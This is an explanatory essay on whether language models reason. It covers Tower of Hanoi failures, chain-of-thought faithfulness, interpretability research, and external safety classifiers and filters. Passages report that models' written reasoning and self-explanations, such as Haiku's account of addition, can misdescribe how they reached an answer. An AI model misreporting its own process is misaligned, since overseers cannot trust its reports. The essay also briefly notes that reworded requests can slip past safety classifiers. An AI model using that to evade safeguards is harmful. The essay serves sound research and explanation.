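However, the Apple results don't quite fit a constant error rate. If the first wrong move on an eight-disc tower usually comes around move 45, the error rate is about one in 45 moves. At that rate, a model would solve only half the five-disc towers, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Errors must become more frequent on taller towers or later in the list of moves.

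To test execution without planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best of a group of open models with up to 32 billion parameters fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include wrong totals, models made more new errors as the number of wrong totals increased. Recent reasoning models were not affected by earlier errors in this way. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

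Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested must have had the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because they carried it out correctly at first. This doesn't quite follow. The solution for eight discs begins with the 31 moves that solve a five-disc tower, with some of the pegs swapped. A model that had memorised short solutions could therefore start a taller tower correctly without having a general plan.

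The clearest evidence that the individual moves were within reach comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved a tower that takes over a million moves by asking for each move in a separate request. For each move, it kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded badly formatted replies as likely mistakes. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

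1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of getting through 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is about 99%. Small models without written reasoning were good enough. But the researchers decided how to divide up the task, and ordinary software kept track of it, so the success is due to the whole system.

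Asking for one move at a time isn't enough by itself. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played move by move, while software showed them each new position and blocked illegal moves. Both failed on shorter towers than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they kept returning to earlier positions. The models also had to read the full history of the game before every move, and there was no voting to catch mistakes. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact heights at which the models failed are uncertain.

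### Do newer models still have the problem?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and claimed that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The article doesn't explain the quirk or mention an independent test, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. It would also be surprising if a single quirk had affected models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google in the same way. Even if later models have improved, that would not make the results for earlier ones wrong.

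Still, his claim is plausible. GPT-5 could already do very long sums in 2025, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro does well on the Blocks World puzzle, even when the researchers disguise it. GPT-4's performance had collapsed in a similar test by Kambhampati's group, so at least some newer models no longer depend on the familiar names. But we can't infer from this how GPT-5.5 would do on the Tower of Hanoi.

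A proper retest would have to use taller towers as well. Apple exposed a limit that Kambhampati calls an "inference horizon", and he thinks newer models have pushed it further out. A model that fails at 12 discs instead of eight can make 16 times as many moves, but it still has a limit. The retest should also keep the model from running code, and start some puzzles with the discs spread across the pegs, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless.

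### Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* concludes that Gemini works through Blocks World like an algorithm, partly because its written reasoning lists which blocks to clear and in what order. Shojaee and colleagues also examined written reasoning and found that, on easy puzzles, Claude often wrote down the right solution early and then kept trying wrong ones. Both analyses assume that the text records what the model is doing, but that assumption may be wrong.

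Written reasoning can affect the answer. In the running-sum task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one go without a chain of thought, while R1 completed over 100, presumably because it could write down its subtotals. But the text can affect an answer without describing how the model found it.

In 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. When the group trained a model only on correct steps, the model still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Kambhampati compares the written steps to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter. He thinks the steps make it easier for the model to retrieve a suitable answer.

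In 2024, researchers at New York University had gone further and replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots. The dots could work as well as readable text, because every extra token, even a meaningless one, gives the model more computation to use. But dots can't store a subtotal or the position of a disc for the model to read back. They should therefore help most when the model can work on different parts of a problem at the same time, and much less when each step depends on the last. The experiment shows that a chain of thought doesn't have to mean anything, as William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine. The text that today's reasoning models write may still be meaningful.

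A 2025 study by Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps leading open reasoning models wrote when answering standard maths questions had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. By the same figures, at least 40% of the steps made more than a minimal difference, so Quanta Magazine goes too far in taking the findings as a sign that the steps may not cause the answer at all. Some of the other steps may have been repetition or checking. If a model works out the same number twice, removing either calculation changes nothing, but removing both might.

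The experiments tested quite different things, and Quanta Magazine doesn't give the size of the models in the wrong-step and dot experiments. Size is relevant because the researchers the magazine interviewed all accept that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones. My best guess from the evidence so far is that the content of the steps matters most when the model needs them to keep track of something, as in a long sum, and least when it could have found the answer without them.

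The written steps can even contradict the answer. In an example from The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, someone asked Google's Gemini whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Gemini correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. A model can also add two numbers by one method and describe a different one when asked how it did the sum.

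OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't show users the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. A summary might misdescribe the computation even if the original text described it accurately. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages accurate descriptions. His doubt seems reasonable, since training that rewards only right answers doesn't reward a model for describing its method correctly.

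### Three claims that the dispute runs together

People on both sides have used these experiments to argue about three different claims: that models fail at long execution, that their written steps are not the process behind the answer, and that they do not reason. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the Apple paper "pretty devastating to LLMs", though he also saw a weakness in its argument. Su and colleagues went from loops in a single puzzle to the conclusion that apparent reasoning is largely not genuine. The evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others:

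| Finding | Models fail at long execution | Written steps are not the process | Models do not reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves on towers of eight or more discs | Strong evidence for models from 2025 | Almost no bearing | Weak evidence, since people lose their place too |
| Correct program for 15 discs | No bearing, since a computer makes the moves | No bearing | Weak evidence against, since the program is a textbook exercise |
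| Right answers despite wrong or irrelevant steps | No bearing | Strong evidence for the models tested | Weak evidence, since the model may reason without writing it down |
| Success on disguised Blocks World puzzles | Some evidence against, for Gemini 3.0 Pro | No bearing | Fairly good evidence against, for this kind of puzzle |

Most people would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. People are also often wrong about how they reached a decision. But a person who understood the puzzle would probably do better if given a simple rule to follow. The 2025 models did no better when given the algorithm, and that still counts against them. They may have had a general procedure that they couldn't carry out reliably, or a set of patterns that worked only for short towers, and we can't tell which from the height at which they failed.

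A better test is to control what the model has learnt and then give it something slightly different. In an Arizona State University experiment described by The Decoder, Zhao and colleagues trained a model from scratch on simple letter puzzles, such as moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. After training on four-letter words, the model failed on words of three or five letters, adding or removing characters to fit the familiar pattern. It had clearly not learnt the general rule. But training only on four-letter puzzles does little to make a model learn one, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the much larger models that have since solved open problems in mathematics.

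## Inside the model when it answers a two-step question

The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Someone who doesn't know this can work it out in two steps, because Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. A chat model that answers immediately, without written reasoning, may take the same two steps internally, or it may have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that it goes straight from one to the other. The reply is the same either way, which is why Block thought that a system's internal structure matters as well as its replies. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't establish which process it used, since its written steps may not describe the computation.

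*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) directly examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, released in October 2024. When the researchers gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it added "Austin".

### How the researchers traced the answer

A model's activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron, a unit that computes one number, often responds to several unrelated things. So the researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates Haiku's neurons using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

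For each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement model's numbers differ from Haiku's. They copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without trying to explain them. Then they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer. They remove the weak links, label each remaining feature based on texts in which it is active, and group similar features by hand. The result is a diagram of the main steps, or circuit.

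In the Dallas circuit, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. That group and the Texas features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

Because the diagram describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that favours capitals, Haiku continued with something other than a capital. The researchers had finalized their labels and groups before running these tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

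### Replacing Texas with California

If the answer depends on an internal Texas step, replacing Texas with another state at that step should change the answer. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

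A stored question-and-answer pair would not behave like this. The Texas features might still become active whenever the model read "Dallas", but the answer would not depend on them. Replacing them would leave "Austin" in place or, if the edit did some damage, garble the reply. It would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento", because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, and hardly anyone is likely to have written that Sacramento is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The result makes sense if a later step takes whichever state is active and supplies its capital.

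Each step still relies on memory. Nobody can deduce that the capital of Texas is Austin, so the model must have learnt it, and it computes the combination of the two facts. Approximate retrieval is a fair description of the second step, since California and "capital" together could retrieve Sacramento by association, with no procedure involved. But if a model can chain such associations, using the result of one as the input to the next, it can answer some questions that it has never seen.

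Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku also has the shortcut, with direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features alongside the route through Texas. Stored association and two-step reasoning both contribute to the same one-word answer. In the California experiment, the researchers forced the California features to a chosen strength and showed that the two-step route can determine the answer, but we can't tell from this how much each route normally contributes.

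### Two steps with other facts

The shortcut makes it hard to measure two-step reasoning from answers alone. For example, a model could correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without knowing her birth year, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in many texts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

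Invented facts rule out shortcuts more firmly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports training models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on made-up facts and then asking them questions that required combining two facts. The models could answer when one fact was invented and the other was real, but they failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps.

The successes are good evidence that models can take two steps internally, since no text could have linked the invented fact to the answer. The failures suggest the ability is limited, because a fully general procedure would work with any two facts the model knew. But a few rounds of extra training may not store a fact the way thousands of mentions during pretraining do. The model might be able to recite an invented fact but not have it available at the right point in the computation.

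Newer models do better with real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought.

| Model | Two-step questions right | Three-step questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

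Accuracy falls faster than we would expect if every step were equally reliable. Gemini answered 60% of two-step questions correctly, which implies an accuracy of about 77% per step. At that rate, it would get about 46% of three-step questions right, but it got 34%. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives 17%, compared with the actual 7%. A likely reason is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. The three-step questions may also have relied on more obscure facts.

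### The same question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Translating a question changes its wording more than paraphrasing it within one language, but much of the circuit stayed the same. Some groups of features did not seem tied to one language, and 20 of the 27 features in those groups were active for all three prompts. These features represented the idea of smallness and the task of finding an opposite, while others represented the language being used.

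The researchers then replaced the features for finding an opposite with features for finding a synonym, taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time, so the French and Chinese answers depended on the same internal step as the English one. The edit was rather forced, since the synonym features had to be six times as active as normal.

This helps explain why an answer can stay the same when a question is reworded, and why it sometimes changes. Only 10 of the 27 shared features were influential enough to appear in all three finished diagrams. Even when two prompts mean the same thing, the model relies partly on different features, and those differences could change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely. English also had stronger links to the output than the other languages did, as if it were the default.

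### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a better place than factual recall to look for a general procedure, because sums can be calculated but facts have to be looked up. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for a sum near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. One of its features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5.

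Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they do, since the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be quite rough:

answer = the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit.

Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had used the method taught in schools, in which it added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But the circuit that produced the answer contained the same features as before, for rough sizes and last digits. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition in different ways. It describes addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it adds using whatever method training produced. The mismatch doesn't prove that Haiku can't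 carry. If it wrote the sum out in columns, the written digits could guide each later step.

It is debatable whether the two paths amount to a general procedure. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries, while a table for the last digits needs only 100. Haiku therefore doesn't need a stored answer for each sum, and it can presumably add pairs that never appeared in its training text. It does rely on a memorised table for the last digits, but so does a child who adds by carrying. But carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas estimating a sum to within 5 is easy for two-digit numbers and very hard for 20-digit ones.

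By the definition used so far, reasoning is general if it gives right answers across problems of a kind, so whether Haiku's addition is general depends on whether the kind is two-digit sums or all addition. It seems fairest to describe Haiku's method as general for small numbers and a set of heuristics for larger ones. Researchers could check this by tracing longer sums to see whether Haiku's errors come from bad estimates.

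The model also uses this method when nobody has asked for a sum. For example, the feature for 6 plus 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model can predict the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A stored citation would not have changed in such an orderly way. Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. When it correctly completes (4 + 5) × 3 with 27, the circuit contains features for the 9.

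### Deleting memorised text from the weights

Lindsey and colleagues studied the activations for particular prompts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, looked for memory in the parameters themselves. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), they tried to remove the parts of a model that store text and see which abilities the model lost as a result.

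Like influence estimates, the method relies on curvature, which is high in directions where a small change to the parameters makes the error rise steeply. A memorised passage typically has its own steep directions, because the model must reproduce the exact words. These directions differ between passages, so they look nearly flat when averaged over a large body of text, while directions that many texts rely on remain steep. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove memorised passages and preserve shared abilities.

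The researchers approximated the curvature using about 20 million tokens of text. Every direction in a layer's parameters pairs an input direction j with an output direction i, and its estimated curvature is

curvature of pair (i, j) = λᵢ × μⱼ.

Here μⱼ measures how strongly the layer's inputs vary along direction j, and λᵢ measures how strongly the error responds to changes along direction i. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs until these made up 60% of the total, then deleted the rest. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, one of Ai2's open models.

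| Ability | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model lost nearly all of its ability to recite but could still follow an argument. If it had answered everything from stored text, it should have lost all of these abilities together. Its recall of facts also varied with how common they were. It mostly retained its ability to name each country's largest city, but its accuracy on the names of company bosses fell by 78%. Widely repeated facts may be stored in directions that many texts share.

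The logic scores slightly overstate how well the model's logic survived the edit, because on some tests in the wider set the original model was close to guessing and its score could hardly fall. It got 15.2% right when it had to keep track of seven shuffled objects, and it scored zero on a bracket-matching test both before and after the edit. But on expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", where its score could have fallen a lot, it rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it did not affect memory alone.

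The edited model got worse at arithmetic. In one problem, it could still plan the solution but failed at the final sum. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

The model may have memorised many sums. Or accurate calculation may need specialised machinery that looks flat on average because most texts don't use it, even though it isn't memory. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which is right, and they cite earlier studies that support each explanation. Haiku's method suggests that both could be partly true, because it uses a memorised table of last digits as part of a calculation. But OLMo is a different model and may add differently.

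### An equation in place of the activations

A general procedure has to represent how the parts of a problem fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that represented only which words were present could not distinguish them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models represent structure by assigning each item a role, as symbolic logic does. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object.

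Their equation turns these pairs into a list of numbers of the kind found inside a model:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Each f is a list of numbers representing an item, such as "cats", and each r is a list representing a role, such as subject. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which ties the item to its role. W and b convert the total to the model's format. The researchers chose the roles, then adjusted the numbers in the equation until its output matched the model's activations as closely as possible.

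The researchers tested the equation on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using six tasks in four domains: arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. At every layer, they replaced the activations for the words and numbers in the problem with the equation's approximation and let the model write its answer. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Equations that left out the roles, or used roles unrelated to the task, did worse.

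The equation also predicts how to edit the model. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. When the researchers subtracted the equation's contribution for the 3 and added the one for an 8, the model answered −34, the correct answer to −2 + 8 × −4. They could also change roles, for example by moving "polite" from the tourists in a sentence to the economists. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. These edits follow the same logic as the California experiment, but they come from a general formula and there are many more of them.

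These results are strong evidence that the model keeps track of structure, but weaker evidence about how it reasons. The equation adds up separate contributions from each item, so it can't multiply 3 by −4. The parts of the network that the researchers did not change have to do that, and they could use a general procedure or something like Haiku's shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues claim only to have described the representations, and they leave open how the network builds and uses them.

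They also checked whether the equation had found a system or just a long list of item-and-role pairs. They withheld certain pairs when fitting it, so a particular word might never appear as the subject of a sentence, and then tested it on inputs that contained those pairs. If the model stored each pair separately, the equation could match the withheld items to their roles only by chance, which would work one time in six with three items. It did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic. Together with Haiku's last-digit table and OLMo's lost sums, this makes arithmetic look less systematic than logic or grammar, though the three studies used different models and methods.

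Even outside arithmetic, the structure is only approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct complex sentences from the activations at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the activations in a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the equation's version of those activations. They infer that the model contains a noisy version of the structure and that the equation removes the noise. They think a neural network comes close to a symbolic system without quite being one.

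*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), published two months earlier, defends a stricter standard. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand one sentence can understand others built from the same parts, and that neural networks don't explain why. A network can infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" without also inferring "Ann introduced someone to Claire". In a symbolic system, both inferences follow from the sentence's form.

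McCoy and colleagues find that structure can emerge from training, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because nothing guarantees that structure will emerge. They cite an experiment in which networks that had only seen "hedgehog" as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when the word was the object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations it has encountered. Such a network's internal representations would look systematic, but it would still fail on a sufficiently unusual question.

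### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations capture a small fraction of what the model does. They published the successes, so the Dallas circuit shows that two-step reasoning can happen inside a model, but not how often it does. The model may process the prompts they couldn't explain quite differently. The method also misses some steps. In the example with opposites, the link from "opposite" to "large" seems to run through Haiku's attention patterns, which the method copies into the replacement model but doesn't explain.

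According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations have replicated and extended the work on tracing circuits. That makes it less likely that the method works only for one company, though it doesn't confirm every detail of the Dallas circuit.

The choice of models also limits these studies. Haiku dates from 2024, and OLMo 2 7B and GPT-OSS-20b are small by current standards. None of the three studies traced a long chain of thought, which is how the leading models solve hard problems. Scaling up would be expensive, since the six tasks on GPT-OSS alone took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Fable 5.2 because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters.

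## Fixed rules and filters outside the model

Some changes in a chatbot's replies come from the software around the model, and outsiders can often tell this without seeing the model's parameters. In late November 2024, users noticed that whenever the name "David Mayer" came up, ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" or "There was an error generating a response" and ended the chat. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, this happened wherever the name appeared in a message, even in the middle of a conversation.

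### The names ChatGPT could not write

404 Media got the same error with the names of the American law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The list soon grew to include the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the American news anchor David Faber, and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the error to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that checks the model's output and stops it before it reaches the user.

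The best evidence for a filter is that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's developer interface or in its Playground, a site for testing models. Both give access to the company's models outside ChatGPT, so a fault in the model itself should have shown up there too, unless ChatGPT was running a different version.

The block also depended on the exact wording of the name. Many users suspected that it protected David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT would talk freely about "David de Rothschild" and crashed only when it started to write "David Mayer". A model that had learnt to avoid the man would presumably have avoided him under both names.

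Users could trigger the block without typing a blocked name. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes its director, Zittrain, as saying that ChatGPT breaks on "a question for which my name is the answer". The filter must therefore have checked the model's replies, and it may also have checked users' messages. A filter also explains why everyone saw the same few words. The model's own refusals would probably vary between attempts because of random sampling.

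ChatGPT's error when writing "David Mayer" seems to have come from a list of blocked names outside the model. Within about a week, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again while the other names still broke it. Deleting one entry from a list would have exactly that effect, whereas retraining a model to handle one name would take far more work. A LessWrong forum post, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, suggested that the cause was instead a "glitch token", one that hardly ever occurs in training text and can make a model behave erratically. That was a reasonable guess, but erratic behaviour would hardly produce the same error message every time.

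OpenAI told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. In *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald, the company said the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection, and a spokesman added that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people for this reason. These statements confirm that a separate tool was responsible but don't describe its rule, so the exact match on letters remains an inference from what users saw.

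The reasons for choosing these names are much less certain. Hood had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica thinks his may have been the first blocked name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. Scorza had written about using European privacy law to have his data deleted. But Zittrain had made no complaint, and nobody could explain why Faber's name was blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objects that Ars Technica was only speculating when it claimed to know why OpenAI had blocked the names.

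That criticism is fair about the motives, and tests ruled out two theories about them. Both professors' work appears in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but when 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there, it got no errors. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT wrote his name normally.

The error message was a scripted answer in the strict sense, like ELIZA's reply to a keyword. A teacher sorting a class list that included a David Mayer and a student asking about the theatre historian of that name would both have seen it. Rewording either request would have made no difference as long as the name came up. Because the model did not write the message, the message is not evidence of how ChatGPT handled other questions.

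The model couldn't explain the block either. When asked about it after the repair, ChatGPT replied "I'm not sure what happened there!" and claimed that it could normally mention any name. A model reads its system prompt but not the code of a filter that acts on its output.

### How another model comes to answer

The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, respond to what a request is about. Unlike a list of names, they can flag a topic without matching particular words. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some work on developing advanced AI models, and distillation, which means using Fable's replies to train a competing model.

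Suppose a student asks Fable 5 about the toxins in snake venom. The classifiers check the request, and Fable answers if they flag nothing. If they flag it, the software sends the request to a less capable Claude model. At launch this was always Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology questions now go to Opus 5, while flagged questions about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. The student sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

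If the student words the same question slightly differently in two separate chats, the classifiers may flag only one version. Fable then answers one version and Opus the other. Their replies may differ in depth or even contradict each other, but that would not show that either model was sensitive to wording.

Comparing wordings within one conversation is no better, because after a switch the apps stay on Opus until the user changes back. Developers can also set up automatic switching, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. For about an hour, the system keeps a record of which model took over a conversation and can send later requests straight to it. A tester who got a fallback and then tried five rewordings in the same conversation might get all six answers from Opus instead of Fable.

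A single reply can come from two models, because the classifiers can stop Fable partway through its answer. If a developer's program displays the text as it arrives, the replacement model can continue from where Fable stopped. A change of style or opinion in the middle of such a reply may therefore come from the switch between models rather than from the question.

Something the user didn't write may also trigger a block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and memories from earlier conversations. If the trigger is in an attached article, the student might reword the question about venom many times without effect. Similarly, someone who switches back to Fable may get another fallback because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

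### The safety margin and its false alarms

No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so developers have to decide which mistakes they prefer. If a classifier blocks only requests that it estimates have more than a 50% chance of being harmful, it will miss some dangerous ones. If it blocks everything above 5%, it will miss fewer but stop many more harmless ones. At the 5% threshold, two wordings of a harmless question that score 4% and 6% would go to different models.

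Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of this kind. The company set the classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifiers, because many bypasses only unlock requests inside the margin.

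False alarms would be common even with a very accurate classifier, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

false alarms = 1% × 999,900 = 9,999.

The classifier would block about 10,100 requests, around 99% of them harmless. A ridiculous false alarm is therefore poor evidence that the system only matches keywords.

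Fable 5 produced some ridiculous fallbacks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the model gave one in response to "What is protein?" the day after its release. By the time the article appeared, the same question, worded the same way, got a normal answer.

Anthropic reported at launch, based on early data, that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no fallback. This is an average over all users. People who never ask about science or security would rarely trigger the classifiers, while a biologist might trigger them often. Sessions also contain different numbers of requests, so we can't calculate from this figure what share of requests the classifiers blocked.

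The rate can be much higher in the affected subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted blocked questions as failures. If the blocked questions were about as easy as the others, the classifiers must have stopped roughly two in five.

The same article gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that went to Opus 4.8. Part of the gap could come from differences between the tasks, since the classifiers didn't choose them at random, but Opus 4.8 also did worse than Fable when it took the exam on its own, passing 15.8% of the tasks.

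Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safeguards since the launch. In late June it introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which it admitted would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In August it relaxed the rules for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, again in the company's own testing.

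Anthropic originally blocked almost all biology questions because harmless and dangerous work can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional researchers have gained much less than students and patients.

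The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic reports only that it checked the classifier still generally catches them. The company also acknowledges that unusually worded requests can get past a classifier, so it also uses other safeguards, such as training the model to decline dangerous requests.

### Signs that the block came from outside

Chat models also learn to refuse some requests themselves, and users often can't tell from the tone whether they've met such a refusal or a block by an outside filter. Other signs are more useful. When a chat included one of ChatGPT's blocked names, users saw an error message and the chat ended. With Fable 5, the reply comes with a notice and the name of another model.

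Developers get more information. When a classifier blocks a request, the developer's program receives a normal response, not an error, in which a field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Another field, the category, names the area of concern. It has five possible values:

| Category | What the request might involve |
|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or other ways of attacking computers |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar biological risks |
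| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Reproducing the model's internal reasoning in its reply |
| general_harms | Another area covered by Anthropic's usage policy |

The category identifies the subject and doesn't imply that the user meant harm. Anthropic notes that harmless work, including in security and the life sciences, can trigger most of these categories.

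In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. They explain that both can appear with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, but the category identifies the classifier responsible. The category can be empty when a refusal doesn't fit any of the named areas, and then it doesn't show whether a classifier or the model refused.

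The amount of text also helps identify where a refusal came from. A model has to write something to decline in words, so a refusal with no output must have come from outside the model. A block partway through a reply is harder to recognise from the text alone because it could look like an ordinary reply that stopped early.

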